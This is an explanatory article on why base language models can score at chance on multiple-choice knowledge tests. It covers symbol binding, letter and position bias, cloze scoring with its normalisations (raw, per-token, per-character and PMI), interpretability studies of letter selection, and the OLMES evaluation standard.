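# Instruction tuning and factual question answering: why a base model that knows the answer can score at chance

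## Base models, instruction tuning and how a factual answer is scored

A large language model is a program that takes some text and estimates what text comes next. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model on examples of requests and good responses, a step called instruction tuning, and usually follow this with training on people's preferences or on rewards. The result is the tuned model that most people use as a chatbot. Researchers test both kinds of model for factual knowledge, often with the same exam questions. The scores can differ a great deal, often for reasons other than a difference in what the models know. A base model can know a fact and still score no better than a guesser, because answering correctly on the test requires more than knowing the fact.

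*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, illustrates how test formats differ with a question from ARC-Easy, a set of real grade-school science questions: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma and (D) quartz. The right answer is iron.

### Predicting the next token

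Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the model outputs 32,000 probabilities that add up to one. To generate writing, the software picks a token (often the most probable), appends it to the text and runs the model again. Given "The capital of Germany is", a pretrained model continues with "Berlin". Given "Earth's core is made mostly of", a decent one should put much of its probability on "iron", since "iron" follows similar words in plenty of its training text.

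Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. The model learns facts in the process because storing some geology, for example, makes text about geology easier to predict.

The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given everything before it. Such products shrink fast. Nine tokens at one in 32,000 each come to about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, as Patel works out. Testers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and leave the order of the answers unchanged. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write the log-probability of an answer *y* after a prompt *x* in this way:

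log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that after the question about Earth's core a model gives "iron" a probability of 0.20, which is a log-probability of −1.6. Suppose also that "basalt" splits into two tokens, "bas" at 0.01 and "alt" at 0.9. Their log-probabilities are −4.6 and −0.1, which add up to −4.7. Because −1.6 is closer to zero than −4.7, "iron" counts as the model's answer.

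### What a base model does with a bare question

Given only a question, a base model produces text that might plausibly follow it in a document. That may be the answer or, as Patel points out, another question, because training text contains lists of questions. The wording of the Earth's core question makes an answer even less likely, because the natural continuation of "which of the following materials?" is a list of materials. A base model that lists four materials has predicted the text well but hasn't answered the question.

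GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020, sometimes continued a question instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares it with InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version. Given a piece of code and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 produced only four lettered options. Ouyang and colleagues chose that prompt to illustrate the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time, so it had the ability but did not use it reliably. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might instead write about theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though continuing a random web page.

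*Becoming self-instruct* (2023) measures this difference as the ratio of "answer-like" to "continuation-like" responses that a model gives to a fixed set of instructions. The ratio excludes answer quality by design, so a model could score perfectly with every answer wrong, or score badly despite having learned many correct facts.

Ending the prompt with "Answer:" helps, but the meaning of the base model's output remains partly ambiguous. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, observe that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers to explain the mistakes. A base model that writes "C" after a multiple-choice question may be reproducing the opening of such a passage. They conclude that testers cannot assume a base model's output is an attempt at the correct answer. They discuss reasoning, and the problem seems smaller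 for simple facts, since correct statements about Earth's core presumably far outnumber instructive errors about it. Still, a wrong answer from a base model is weaker evidence of ignorance than the same answer from a tuned model.

### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning starts with next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on different data. Each example pairs a request with a good response, and training typically counts only errors in predicting the response. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired labelers. They then had labelers rank alternative outputs, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as a reward to train the first model further.

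Both kinds of tuning use far less computing than pretraining. They took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike conclude from this difference that tuning has limited room to teach new capabilities, so it can be thought of as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The argument is fairly good, though it doesn't show which particular gains came from unlocking and which from learning.

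A tuned model also needs a sign of where the request ends and the response begins. Developers add new tokens to the vocabulary only to mark these boundaries, because words like "User" and "Model" also appear in ordinary text. The fixed arrangement of these markers around a conversation is called the chat template. For the question about Earth's core, the template puts a marker that opens the user's turn before the question and a marker that opens the assistant's turn after it. In the tuning data, a good response always followed the second marker, and Chan and colleagues argue that this justifies treating a tuned model's output as an attempt to be right.

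Leaving the template out can make a tuned model look worse than it is. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that adding the template raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a tuned model from Meta, from 84.5% to 91.0% on English multiple-choice items and from 33.5% to 80.5% on multiple-choice items built from symbols.

### MMLU, chance level and solved examples

The best-known test of this kind is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and kept about 14,000 of them for the test set. To measure what models had learned in pretraining, they gave GPT-3, the main model they examined, no task-specific training.

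With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level. Luck typically moves a guesser's score by a few tenths of a point on 14,000 questions and by about three points on 200. A program that always answers "A" also scores about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, and so does a model whose preferences among the letters are unrelated to the options beside them. In the 2020 results, the GPT-3 models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%.

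Hendrycks and colleagues obtained those scores with few-shot prompting, placing five solved questions from the same subject before each test question. For the question about Earth's core, these would be five other science questions, each with its options, the word "Answer:" and the correct letter. None of them needs to mention geology, because their purpose is to show the model that it is continuing a document in which a single letter follows "Answer:". Without these examples, the largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU, roughly six points lower than with them.

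Elicitation is researchers' term for the prompting, scoring, sampling or brief tuning that brings out what a model can do. Any test score depends on both the model and the elicitation, and either can cause a poor score.

MMLU has since become too easy to separate strong models. When Hugging Face replaced its public leaderboard with a harder one, its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reported that models were reaching baseline human performance on MMLU and ARC. Multiple-choice tests remain useful for base models, though, because, as Gu and colleagues explain, tasks that require free writing tend to give less signal early in training and for small models.

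### Three ways to score one answer

**Comparing the letters.** The tester gives the model the question, the four labelled options and "Answer:", then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The model gets the point if the correct letter has the highest probability of the four. This is the original MMLU method, and it is lenient in that the correct letter doesn't have to be the most probable token overall. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates this with a model whose most probable next token is "Zygote", but which still earns the point because the correct letter ranks first among the four. The method also requires symbol binding, the ability to connect an answer with its label, which makes it harder for some models. If the correct answer is iron, labelled B, a model could put a high probability on the word "iron", spread its probability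 evenly over the four letters, and score at chance.

**Comparing the answer texts.** In cloze scoring, the tester removes the list of options, leaves the question and "Answer:", and computes the log-probability of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn. This method doesn't use letters and stays close to the pretraining task. However, long or unusual answers tend to get lower probabilities, which testers try to correct by normalising. Because the prompt doesn't list the alternatives, the method can't be used for questions where an option is "none of the above". Removing the list also leaves the question about Earth's core referring to "the following materials" without naming any.

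The choice between these two methods can decide whether a model appears to know anything. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an openly available base model, on ARC-Easy, the set that contains the Earth's core question. It scored 72.4% by cloze scoring and 26.5% by letter. After inspecting the model's output, they attributed the chance-level results to a failure to follow the task and output format. Cloze scoring can also badly understate what a model knows. On ARC's harder set, Mistral-7B, a stronger base model, scored 50.1% by cloze and 72.4% by letter.

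One way to score a model is to have it generate text and check that text for either a letter or the answer itself. This works even when a company hides its model's probabilities, which is why Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) switched to generated letters. With the usual setting of always taking the most probable token, "B" or "iron" has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the three other options. The model also has to stop, or at least write something from which a program can extract the answer. A human examiner would accept "Iron", "Fe" or "mostly iron, with some nickel", but a program that looks for an exact match would accept only the first. Biderman and colleagues call the difficulty of judging whether two phrasings mean the same thing the Key Problem of evaluation. The best automatic tools for doing this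 are language models, which are also what is being tested.

A common solution is to prescribe the format of the answer, but the score then also depends on how well the model follows instructions. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, scores generated answers in a specified format. It acknowledges that this may mix recall of regional knowledge with instruction-following, but treats instruction-following as a minimal requirement for modern models. That assumption is reasonable for the 19 tuned models it lists, but would be a poor one for a base model. Open-ended questions are not always harder for a base model than multiple-choice ones, though. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.5% on open-ended English items and 62.5% on multiple-choice ones.

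### Holding a fact and getting credit for it

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tried to separate a model's preference for the right answer from its skill at answering. They converted 88,910 multiple-choice questions into plain statements, one for each option. A question about Earth's core would become four sentences of the form "Earth's core is primarily composed of iron", without the question, the list of options or the option letters. A model scored a point if it gave the true statement the highest average log-probability per token. They tested 95 models this way and also prompted the same models to answer the questions in the normal way.

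Accuracy at ranking statements rose slowly with model size and differed little between base and tuned models. Prompted accuracy rose steeply, and it overtook ranking accuracy at smaller sizes in tuned models than in base models. Small models often did worse when prompted than when ranking statements. Bondielli and colleagues take this to mean that tuning mostly improves how well a model turns its preferences into answers, and that a prompted score reflects both the preferences and this ability. Their ranking test is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. It is still sensitive to wording, and large models did far better when prompted, so the ranking evidently misses some of what they know.

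A model can "know" a fact in three senses. It holds the fact about Earth's core if something in its weights favours iron over the alternatives and some form of elicitation could bring that out. It can produce the fact if it outputs "iron" when asked the question. It produces the fact in the accepted form if its output is one the scorer counts, such as "B" on a line of its own. A model can hold a fact without being able to produce it, or produce it without using the accepted form. A scorer that checks only for the letter gives zero in both cases, the same score it gives a model that was never trained on the fact.

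## Choosing a letter: why a model that knows the answer can score at chance

To answer the question about Earth's core in letter format, a model has to judge how well basalt, iron, magma and quartz each fit the question, pick iron, find the label beside it, and output "B". Only the first two steps require some knowledge of geology. The last two steps are the same for a question on Roman law, so a model that can't do them will fail on every subject, however much it knows.

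The model also can't have memorised that iron is option B. "Iron" follows phrases about Earth's core in many documents, but iron's letter is specific to this prompt, and another test might list it as D. The model has to work out the letter from the prompt each time.

### Reordering the options

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named symbol binding and tested for it by shuffling the options. A model that has connected each option with its label should choose the same option wherever it appears. In one of their examples, GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability when the options were ordered pizza, lollipop, French beans. It did so again when the order was reversed, so its choice changed from pizza to French beans.

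To measure this, they gave a model each question with its options in every possible order, which for four options means 24 prompts, and recorded which option it chose. The score for a question is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent option. A model that picks iron in all 24 scores 100%, and so does one that picks quartz in all 24, because the measure ignores whether the choice is right. The lowest possible score is 25%, since the model must choose at least one of the four options six or more times. A model that always outputs "A" gets that minimum, because each option is labeled A in six of the orders.

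On 100 science questions from the OpenBookQA test, GPT-2 scored close to 25%, as did CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 further trained on program code, and Curie, a smaller InstructGPT model. The largest InstructGPT model and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, chose very consistently, and GPT-3 was about half as consistent. Including solved examples in the prompt raised scores across models.

OpenAI built both Codex and the largest InstructGPT model by training GPT-3 further, so the extra training evidently supplied much of the skill. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code helps because programs constantly use names and index numbers to stand for other things. But size seems to matter too, since CodeParrot had training on code and Curie had instruction tuning, and neither did much better than the minimum.

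The same models show how much binding can affect a test score. Robinson and colleagues scored them by letter and by cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters. The table gives accuracy with five solved examples, using the best of three cloze variants in each case.

| Test | GPT-3, cloze | GPT-3, letter | InstructGPT, cloze | InstructGPT, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
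| OpenBookQA (science) | 57.4% | 41.4% | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4% | 70.8% | 82.4% | 97.6% |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2% | 50.2% | 66.8% | 89.6% |

On OpenBookQA the two models are one point apart by cloze scoring and 36 points apart by letter. The cloze scores give almost no evidence that tuning taught GPT-3 a lot of science, though anyone who saw only the letter scores would probably conclude that it had. Binding may not account for all 36 points. The letter format also shows all the options together, so a model that can use the list can compare them, and InstructGPT's letter scores are well above its cloze scores on all three tests.

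### Why failure gives 25% and not zero

A model that fails at binding still outputs a letter, and some of its letters will be right by luck, as with the program that always answers "A". To score zero, the model would have to avoid the correct letter on every question, which would require knowing both the answer and its label.

The same holds for less extreme habits. Suppose a model outputs letter *i* on a share *qᵢ* of the questions, regardless of what the options say, and *i* is the right answer on a share *aᵢ*. Its expected score is the sum of *qᵢaᵢ* over the letters. If the right answers are spread evenly over *n* letters, every *aᵢ* is 1/*n*, and the expected score is also 1/*n* whatever the model's habits are. If they are spread unevenly, the habits matter. For example, if 60 of 200 answers are A, a model that always outputs "A" scores 30%, which could be mistaken for slight knowledge.

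Most models are somewhere between perfect binding and none. A simplified formula for their expected accuracy is:

accuracy = b·k + (1 − b)/n

Here *k* is the share of questions on which the model favours the right option, whether from knowledge or by luck, and *b* is the share on which binding works. When binding works, the model's letter matches the option it favours, so these questions contribute *b·k* to its accuracy. On the rest, its letter is unrelated to the option it favours and is right one time in *n*.

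A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test scores 25% if binding never works, 42.5% (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25) if binding works on half the questions, and 60% only if binding always works. When *b* is zero, *k* drops out of the formula, so models that know 90% and 30% of the answers both score 25%.

The formula assumes that the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. It also assumes that binding is equally likely to fail whether or not the model knows the answer. The second assumption is doubtful, for reasons given below.

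Still, the formula gives a rough sense of the size of the problem. If we use the cloze score as *k*, GPT-NeoX-20B's scores on ARC-Easy (72.4% by cloze and 26.5% by letter) give a *b* of about 0.03, and GPT-3's scores on OpenBookQA give about 0.5. InstructGPT's scores on OpenBookQA give about 1.6, which is impossible, so its cloze score must understate what the model can work out when it sees the options. These estimates are rough, and *b* is easier to measure on a test where *k* is known to be 1.

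### A test with the answer in the prompt

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. Each item states a fact and then asks for it: "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Four labelled colours follow, and the model has to give the letter beside yellow. The model needs no stored knowledge about corn, since the prompt contains the answer. When the researchers removed the options and let the models state the colour in words, every model got 100% with three solved examples, so any error in the letter version must come from the format.

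They also moved the right answer through all the positions and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the same letter scores at chance. An early version of the paper used two options, which made chance 50%, and reported the results for each position separately. The table shows some of those results next to results for HellaSwag, a harder test in which the model picks the best completion of a sentence. Olmo is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and Llama 2 is an older family from Meta.

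| Model | Colours, answer at A | Colours, answer at B | HellaSwag, answer at A | HellaSwag, answer at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, base | 97% | 52% | 85% | 22% |
| Olmo 7B, tuned | 100% | 99% | 83% | 84% |
| Olmo 1.7 7B, base, early in training | 1% | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Olmo 1.7 7B, base, finished | 99% | 99% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 100% | 97% | 92% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 98% | 92% | 52% | 93% |

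The early Olmo 1.7 is a very clear example. It correctly gave yellow as the colour of corn every time, yet it answered "B" on 99.5% of the letter questions and averaged 51%. The original Olmo 7B base model partly failed, averaging 75% on the colours, while its tuned version made almost no mistakes.

The failing models still put probability on the letters. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, the early Olmo 1.7 couldn't separate one letter from the other. So a model can pick up from the solved examples that a letter comes next without being able to tell which letter is correct. A tester who checked only whether the output was a valid letter would miss this failure.

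A model that passes the colour test can still score poorly on harder questions. The finished Olmo 1.7 got 99% on the colours, but on HellaSwag it chose "A" in both orders for 94% of the questions and averaged 53%. Llama 2 7B, also nearly perfect on the colours, averaged 59% on HellaSwag before tuning and 72% after.

One plausible explanation is that a model's preference for a letter competes with its evidence for an option. When the prompt states that corn is yellow, the evidence is so strong that the preference hardly matters. When two sentence endings both seem reasonable, even a mild preference for "A" can determine the answer. Binding would then appear to fail mostly on questions where the model is unsure, which would break the formula's independence assumption. The results for the original Olmo 7B are consistent with this explanation. Its 75% on the colours implies a *b* of 0.5. If it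 knew as much as its tuned version, which averaged about 83% on HellaSwag, the formula would predict a score of about 67% for the base model, but it scored 53%. Tuning may also have improved the model's judgement of sentence endings, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

If a model fails on the colours, a chance score on a knowledge test is almost no evidence of what it knows. If it passes, the score is some evidence of weak knowledge, although a model with modest knowledge could also score at chance because of a strong letter preference.

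### Preferring a letter and preferring a position

A model that keeps choosing "A" might favour the letter itself (letter bias) or whichever option comes first (position bias). An ordinary test can't distinguish the two, because A always comes first, but changing the labels helps. With the labels A and B, the early Olmo 1.7 nearly always chose the second option on the colour task. With C and D, it mostly chose the first, scoring 91% when the answer was at C and 24% when it was at D. A fixed preference for one position can't produce this reversal.

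A model's preferred letter can also differ between datasets. The original Olmo 7B base model chose "A" in both orders on 69% of its HellaSwag questions and "B" in both orders on 76% of its MMLU questions. Tuning can also reverse a preference. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 7B leaned towards "A" as a base model and towards "B" after tuning.

Some of these biases seem to have a shallow cause. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe work by Li and Gao on GPT-2, which tends to answer "A" when the prompt has no solved examples. Li and Gao substantially reduced that tendency by changing a single vector inside the model. Testers can also average over option orders without changing the model. Robinson and colleagues mention a method that moves each option through every label and adds up its probabilities. That should cancel a constant preference for one letter, but it can't recover an answer from a model whose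 letter choices carry no information about the options.

A more thorough remedy is to tune the model on multiple-choice data. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed a form of tuning specifically to strengthen the link between a letter and its option.

### When a base model acquires the skill

A model can also learn binding in pretraining. For the final version of their paper, Wiegreffe and colleagues returned to four options and tested saved copies of a newer Olmo 7B base model from different points in its training. The model scored 25% on the colours after 50,000 training steps, which is chance, and 97% after 100,000, with most of the gain between steps 80,000 and 100,000. Its score fell to 81% at 200,000 steps, then reached 100% by the end of training, at about 652,000.

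Because *k* is 1 on this task, the formula converts these scores directly into values of *b*, which are, in order, 0, 0.96, 0.75 and 1. The drop from 0.96 to 0.75 suggests that the skill is not entirely stable once a model has it.

At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the right letter usually had the highest probability of the four, but only by a small margin. It took nearly all the probability only after much more training. A small lead is enough when a tester compares only the four letters, but it may not be enough when the model has to generate its answer.

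The finished base model and its tuned version both score 100% on the colour task. With binding in place, tuning added almost nothing on the MMLU knowledge test, where the base model scored 53% and the tuned model 53.5%. On HellaSwag, however, tuning raised the score from 39% to 62.4%, so it must have changed something that the colour task doesn't capture, perhaps the way the model weighs close alternatives.

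### Where the letter comes from inside a model

Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked inside models that answer well, mainly the tuned Olmo 7B, which passes text through 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a larger block that processes each position separately. The last position in the prompt matters most here because the model predicts the letter from it.

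Their main method was activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state to see whether the output changes. For the colour task, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt where yellow is at A, so that it answers "A".
2. Run it on the same question with yellow at B, so that it answers "B", and save the internal state after each layer.
3. Run the first prompt again, but at one layer replace the state at the last position with the saved one.
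4. Check whether the answer changes to "B", and repeat for every layer.

Replacing the state before layer 24 did not change the predicted letter, but replacing it at layer 24 did, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for the effect. Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then widened the gap between the chosen letter and the others. The larger blocks raised the scores of all four letters, which helped the model output a letter but not choose which one. In any one layer, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected the letters.

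The important layers were largely the same for the colours, HellaSwag and MMLU, even though the model's accuracy on them ranged from 53.5% to 100%. This is consistent with a general mechanism for producing letters, separate from knowledge of any subject.

The mechanism also seems to be built around familiar labels. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the model's intermediate layers still gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. The model switched to the correct labels only at layer 29. This might be why some models have trouble with unusual labels.

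### Deciding first and binding later

These experiments examined only the last position in the prompt, and by then a model has already read all the options. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) looked at earlier positions to find when the model settles on an option. It tested two tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy and a version of the colour task that says "this object" instead of corn.

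They used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal state. One probe used the state at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. It did well from the middle layers onwards. When trained only on science questions, it also ranked the options perfectly on the colour task across a wide range of layers, so it had apparently detected a fairly general signal that an option is right.

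A second probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. In the middle layers, it could do this at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". At the answer prompt itself, the probe could predict the choice only in the later layers.

In an ordinary prompt, B is always the second option, so a probe that predicts "B" might be detecting either the letter or the position. Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels but left the option texts in place, so that the second option might be labeled D, and applied the same probes without retraining them. After the last option, the probes predicted the position of the winning text but not its letter. Near the point of output, they predicted its letter instead. For the Earth's core question, such a model would first represent something like "the second option" and convert it into "B" only when it had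 to answer.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also changed the signals and measured the effect on the output. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the intended letter became as strong as in an unaltered run. In one experiment, they swapped the "this option is right" signal between the right option and a wrong one. In prompts with swapped labels, this shifted the output toward the wrong option's letter, with a score of 0.87 in Llama and 0.45 in Qwen. The signal for whether an option is right therefore influences which letter the model gives.

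Changing the signal for the overall winner had a negligible effect at the end of the options, where the probe could read the winner easily, but a very large effect at the last token before the answer. Wong and colleagues conclude that the early signal doesn't control the letter by itself, and that, only after it reaches the answer prompt, the model converts its decision into a form that does. How it makes that conversion is still fairly unclear.

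### How far this carries over to base models

The evidence that base models can fail only at choosing the letter is strong, because the colour task tests this directly. The early Olmo models had the answer in the prompt and could repeat it in words, but they still scored at chance when they had to answer by letter.

The evidence about what happens inside such a model is much weaker. Wong and colleagues studied two small tuned models and warn that where these signals appear may vary with a model's size and training. They also didn't measure letter or position bias. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only questions that the model had answered correctly. Both studies therefore mostly describe how binding works when it succeeds. For the failing Olmo models, Wiegreffe and colleagues checked which tokens each layer favoured, but they note that this method can miss information that a layer holds in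 some other form. It can't show whether the model had settled on yellow before it output the wrong letter.

If deciding and binding are separate in tuned models, a base model could plausibly do one without the other. But a base model at chance might also fail earlier, by never comparing the options. Running the probes of Wong and colleagues on the Olmo 7B copy from step 50,000 would help distinguish these cases. If a probe could find the winning option after the last line of the list, the model would have decided on an option but failed to bind it to its letter. If the probe couldn't find it, better binding alone probably wouldn't raise the score.

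## Scoring the answer text instead of the letter

Cloze scoring compares the probabilities of the answer texts, so it doesn't depend on symbol binding. According to Gu and colleagues, the method dates from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), where GPT-3 performed much better with it. But answer texts differ in length and familiarity, and how the tester compares them can change a score by more than 20 points.

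### Four ways to compute the score

Let P(a | q) be the probability of answer *a* after question *q*. Testers commonly use one of four scores, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer:

- raw: log P(a | q), the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities
- per token: log P(a | q) / number of tokens in *a*
- per character: log P(a | q) / number of characters in *a*
- PMI: log P(a | q) − log P(a | u)

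In the last formula, *u* is a prompt such as "Answer:" with no question before it. PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. The GPT-3 paper usually divides by the number of tokens and uses a version of PMI on a few tests. Meta's Llama papers mostly divide by the number of characters.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.", a much rarer way to write the correct answer. The table below adds a third option and uses invented numbers to show how the four scores can disagree.

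| Option | Tokens | Characters | Raw, after the question | Raw, after "Answer:" alone | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 | 6 | −3.0 | −7.0 | −3.0 | −0.50 | 4.0 |
| U.S. of A. | 6 | 10 | −9.0 | −18.0 | −1.5 | −0.90 | 9.0 |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 7 | 32 | −9.8 | −14.0 | −1.4 | −0.31 | 4.2 |

Canada has the highest raw score, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has the highest score under both length-based methods, and the right answer, "U.S. of A.", has the highest PMI. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines does well per token because "Saint Vincent" makes the rest of the name nearly certain, so the last five tokens barely lower its total log-probability. The PMI of "U.S. of A." is highest because the question makes it about 8,100 times more probable (e⁹), compared with about 55 times for Canada (e⁴). With other numbers, PMI could give the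 wrong answer.

Real scores shift in the same way. *Arkios* (2026), which describes an English-Nepali model, reports 68.5% by raw score and 64.2% per character on ARC-Easy, with no solved examples in the prompt. On the harder ARC-Challenge, per-character scoring raised the result from 34.1% to 36.6%. With ten solved examples, per-character scoring helped slightly on ARC-Easy too. The developers also withdrew an earlier ARC-Challenge score of 43.4%, which came from a sample of 500 questions and had no record of the normalisation used.

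### Why the most probable text can be the wrong answer

Dividing by length offsets the raw score's bias towards short answers, though nobody has a firm theory of why it works as well as it does. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that models may assign some probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, and the lost probability adds up over a long answer. They also suggest that the number of tokens roughly tracks how rare a phrase is, in which case dividing by length would act as a crude form of PMI.

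Common phrases have an advantage too, whatever the question. On OpenBookQA, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-3 models pick the most probable answer without seeing the question. The 2.7-billion-parameter model was right 10% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance, so the wrong options in this test tend to be more familiar phrases. Adding the question raised its raw score to only 17.2%. The same model scored 27.2% with per-token scoring and 42.8% with PMI scoring.

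The largest GPT-3, with about 65 times as many parameters, scored 33.2% raw, 43.8% per token and 58.0% by PMI. Comparing the small model's PMI score with the large model's raw score would make the small model look better at science.

PMI isn't always the best choice. With the largest GPT-3, the raw score reached 73.5% on ARC-Easy and PMI only 63.3%, perhaps because the correct answers there are often stock phrases. On HellaSwag, the per-token score reached 77.2% and PMI only 53.5%. Many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are odd even out of context, and PMI removes that clue by subtracting how probable each ending is without the context.

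None of these formulas helps with "none of the above", because each option's score depends only on the question and the option's own text. If the question about Earth's core had "none of the above" as a fifth option, replacing "iron" with "granite" would make that fifth option correct without changing its score.

### Surface form competition

A model spreads its probability over every possible text, including texts that aren't among the options. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, it may put most of its probability on "bathtub". If the listed answer is "whirlpool bath", that answer gets only a small share and can score below "puddle", even though the model gives some kind of bath a high probability. Holtzman and colleagues called this surface form competition because different wordings of one idea compete for the same probability.

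To test how much competition between wordings matters, they reversed the questions in COPA, a two-option test of cause and effect. Normally, the tester gives the model "The bar closed because" and compares the probabilities of two causes. In the reversed version, the tester gives the model one cause at a time, as in "It was 3 AM so", and compares how probable each cause makes "the bar closed". The scored text is identical for both options, so rival wordings can't take probability from just one of them. In one example, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the cause's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the normal direction. In the reversed direction, the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12.

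The overall results are less convincing than that example. If competing wordings were holding down the raw scores, reversing the questions should have raised them, but it did so at only four of the eight model sizes. The largest GPT-3 fell from 85.2% to 83.6% when the questions were reversed, but scored 89.2% with PMI on the original questions. The reversed questions read less naturally, which may hide some of the benefit of reversing them. Still, PMI's advantage probably comes partly from other sources, such as correcting for common phrases.

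Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms can't affect the result. If the total probability left outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the winner would stay the same even if all of that remainder belonged to synonyms of the runner-up. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, for example, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so synonyms can't change the answer.

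Showing the options in the prompt often satisfies this condition, because models then put most of their probability on those options. Cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt, so their exact texts get very little probability and the condition rarely helps.

Listing the options can make a base model less accurate. Two of the three base models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, GPT-3 Curie and OPT 30B, scored best with the bare question, the prompt that led them to give the answer choices the least probability. The researchers recommended leaving out the options and using PMI for base models, and using lettered options without normalisation for tuned ones. They tested models from 2023 or earlier, and many later base models handle letters well.

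### The OLMES standard

Researchers often combined these choices differently and didn't always document them. For example, published ARC-Challenge scores for the base model Falcon-7B ranged from 42.4% to 47.9%, even though they all used cloze scoring. Gu and colleagues designed OLMES to fix every choice in advance for ten multiple-choice tests.

OLMES gives every model the same five solved examples for each test. The researchers picked them by hand from the test's training set, checking their quality and balancing the correct letters to avoid, for example, four As and one B. To choose one normalisation formula for each test, they tried all four on 15 base models.

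| Score | Tests |
|---|---|
| Per character | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, Social IQa |
| PMI | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA |
| Raw | BoolQ, WinoGrande |

PMI was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, and dividing by character count was best for all 15 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, PMI was best slightly more often, but it takes more compute because the model must also score every answer without the question. BoolQ needs no length correction because its only answers are "yes" and "no". In WinoGrande, the scored text is the same for both options, so normalisation makes no difference.

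Using the same formula for every model on a test lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on average, compared with choosing the best formula for each model. Other researchers have since adopted these settings, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the same normalisations for the eight tests in the table's first two rows.

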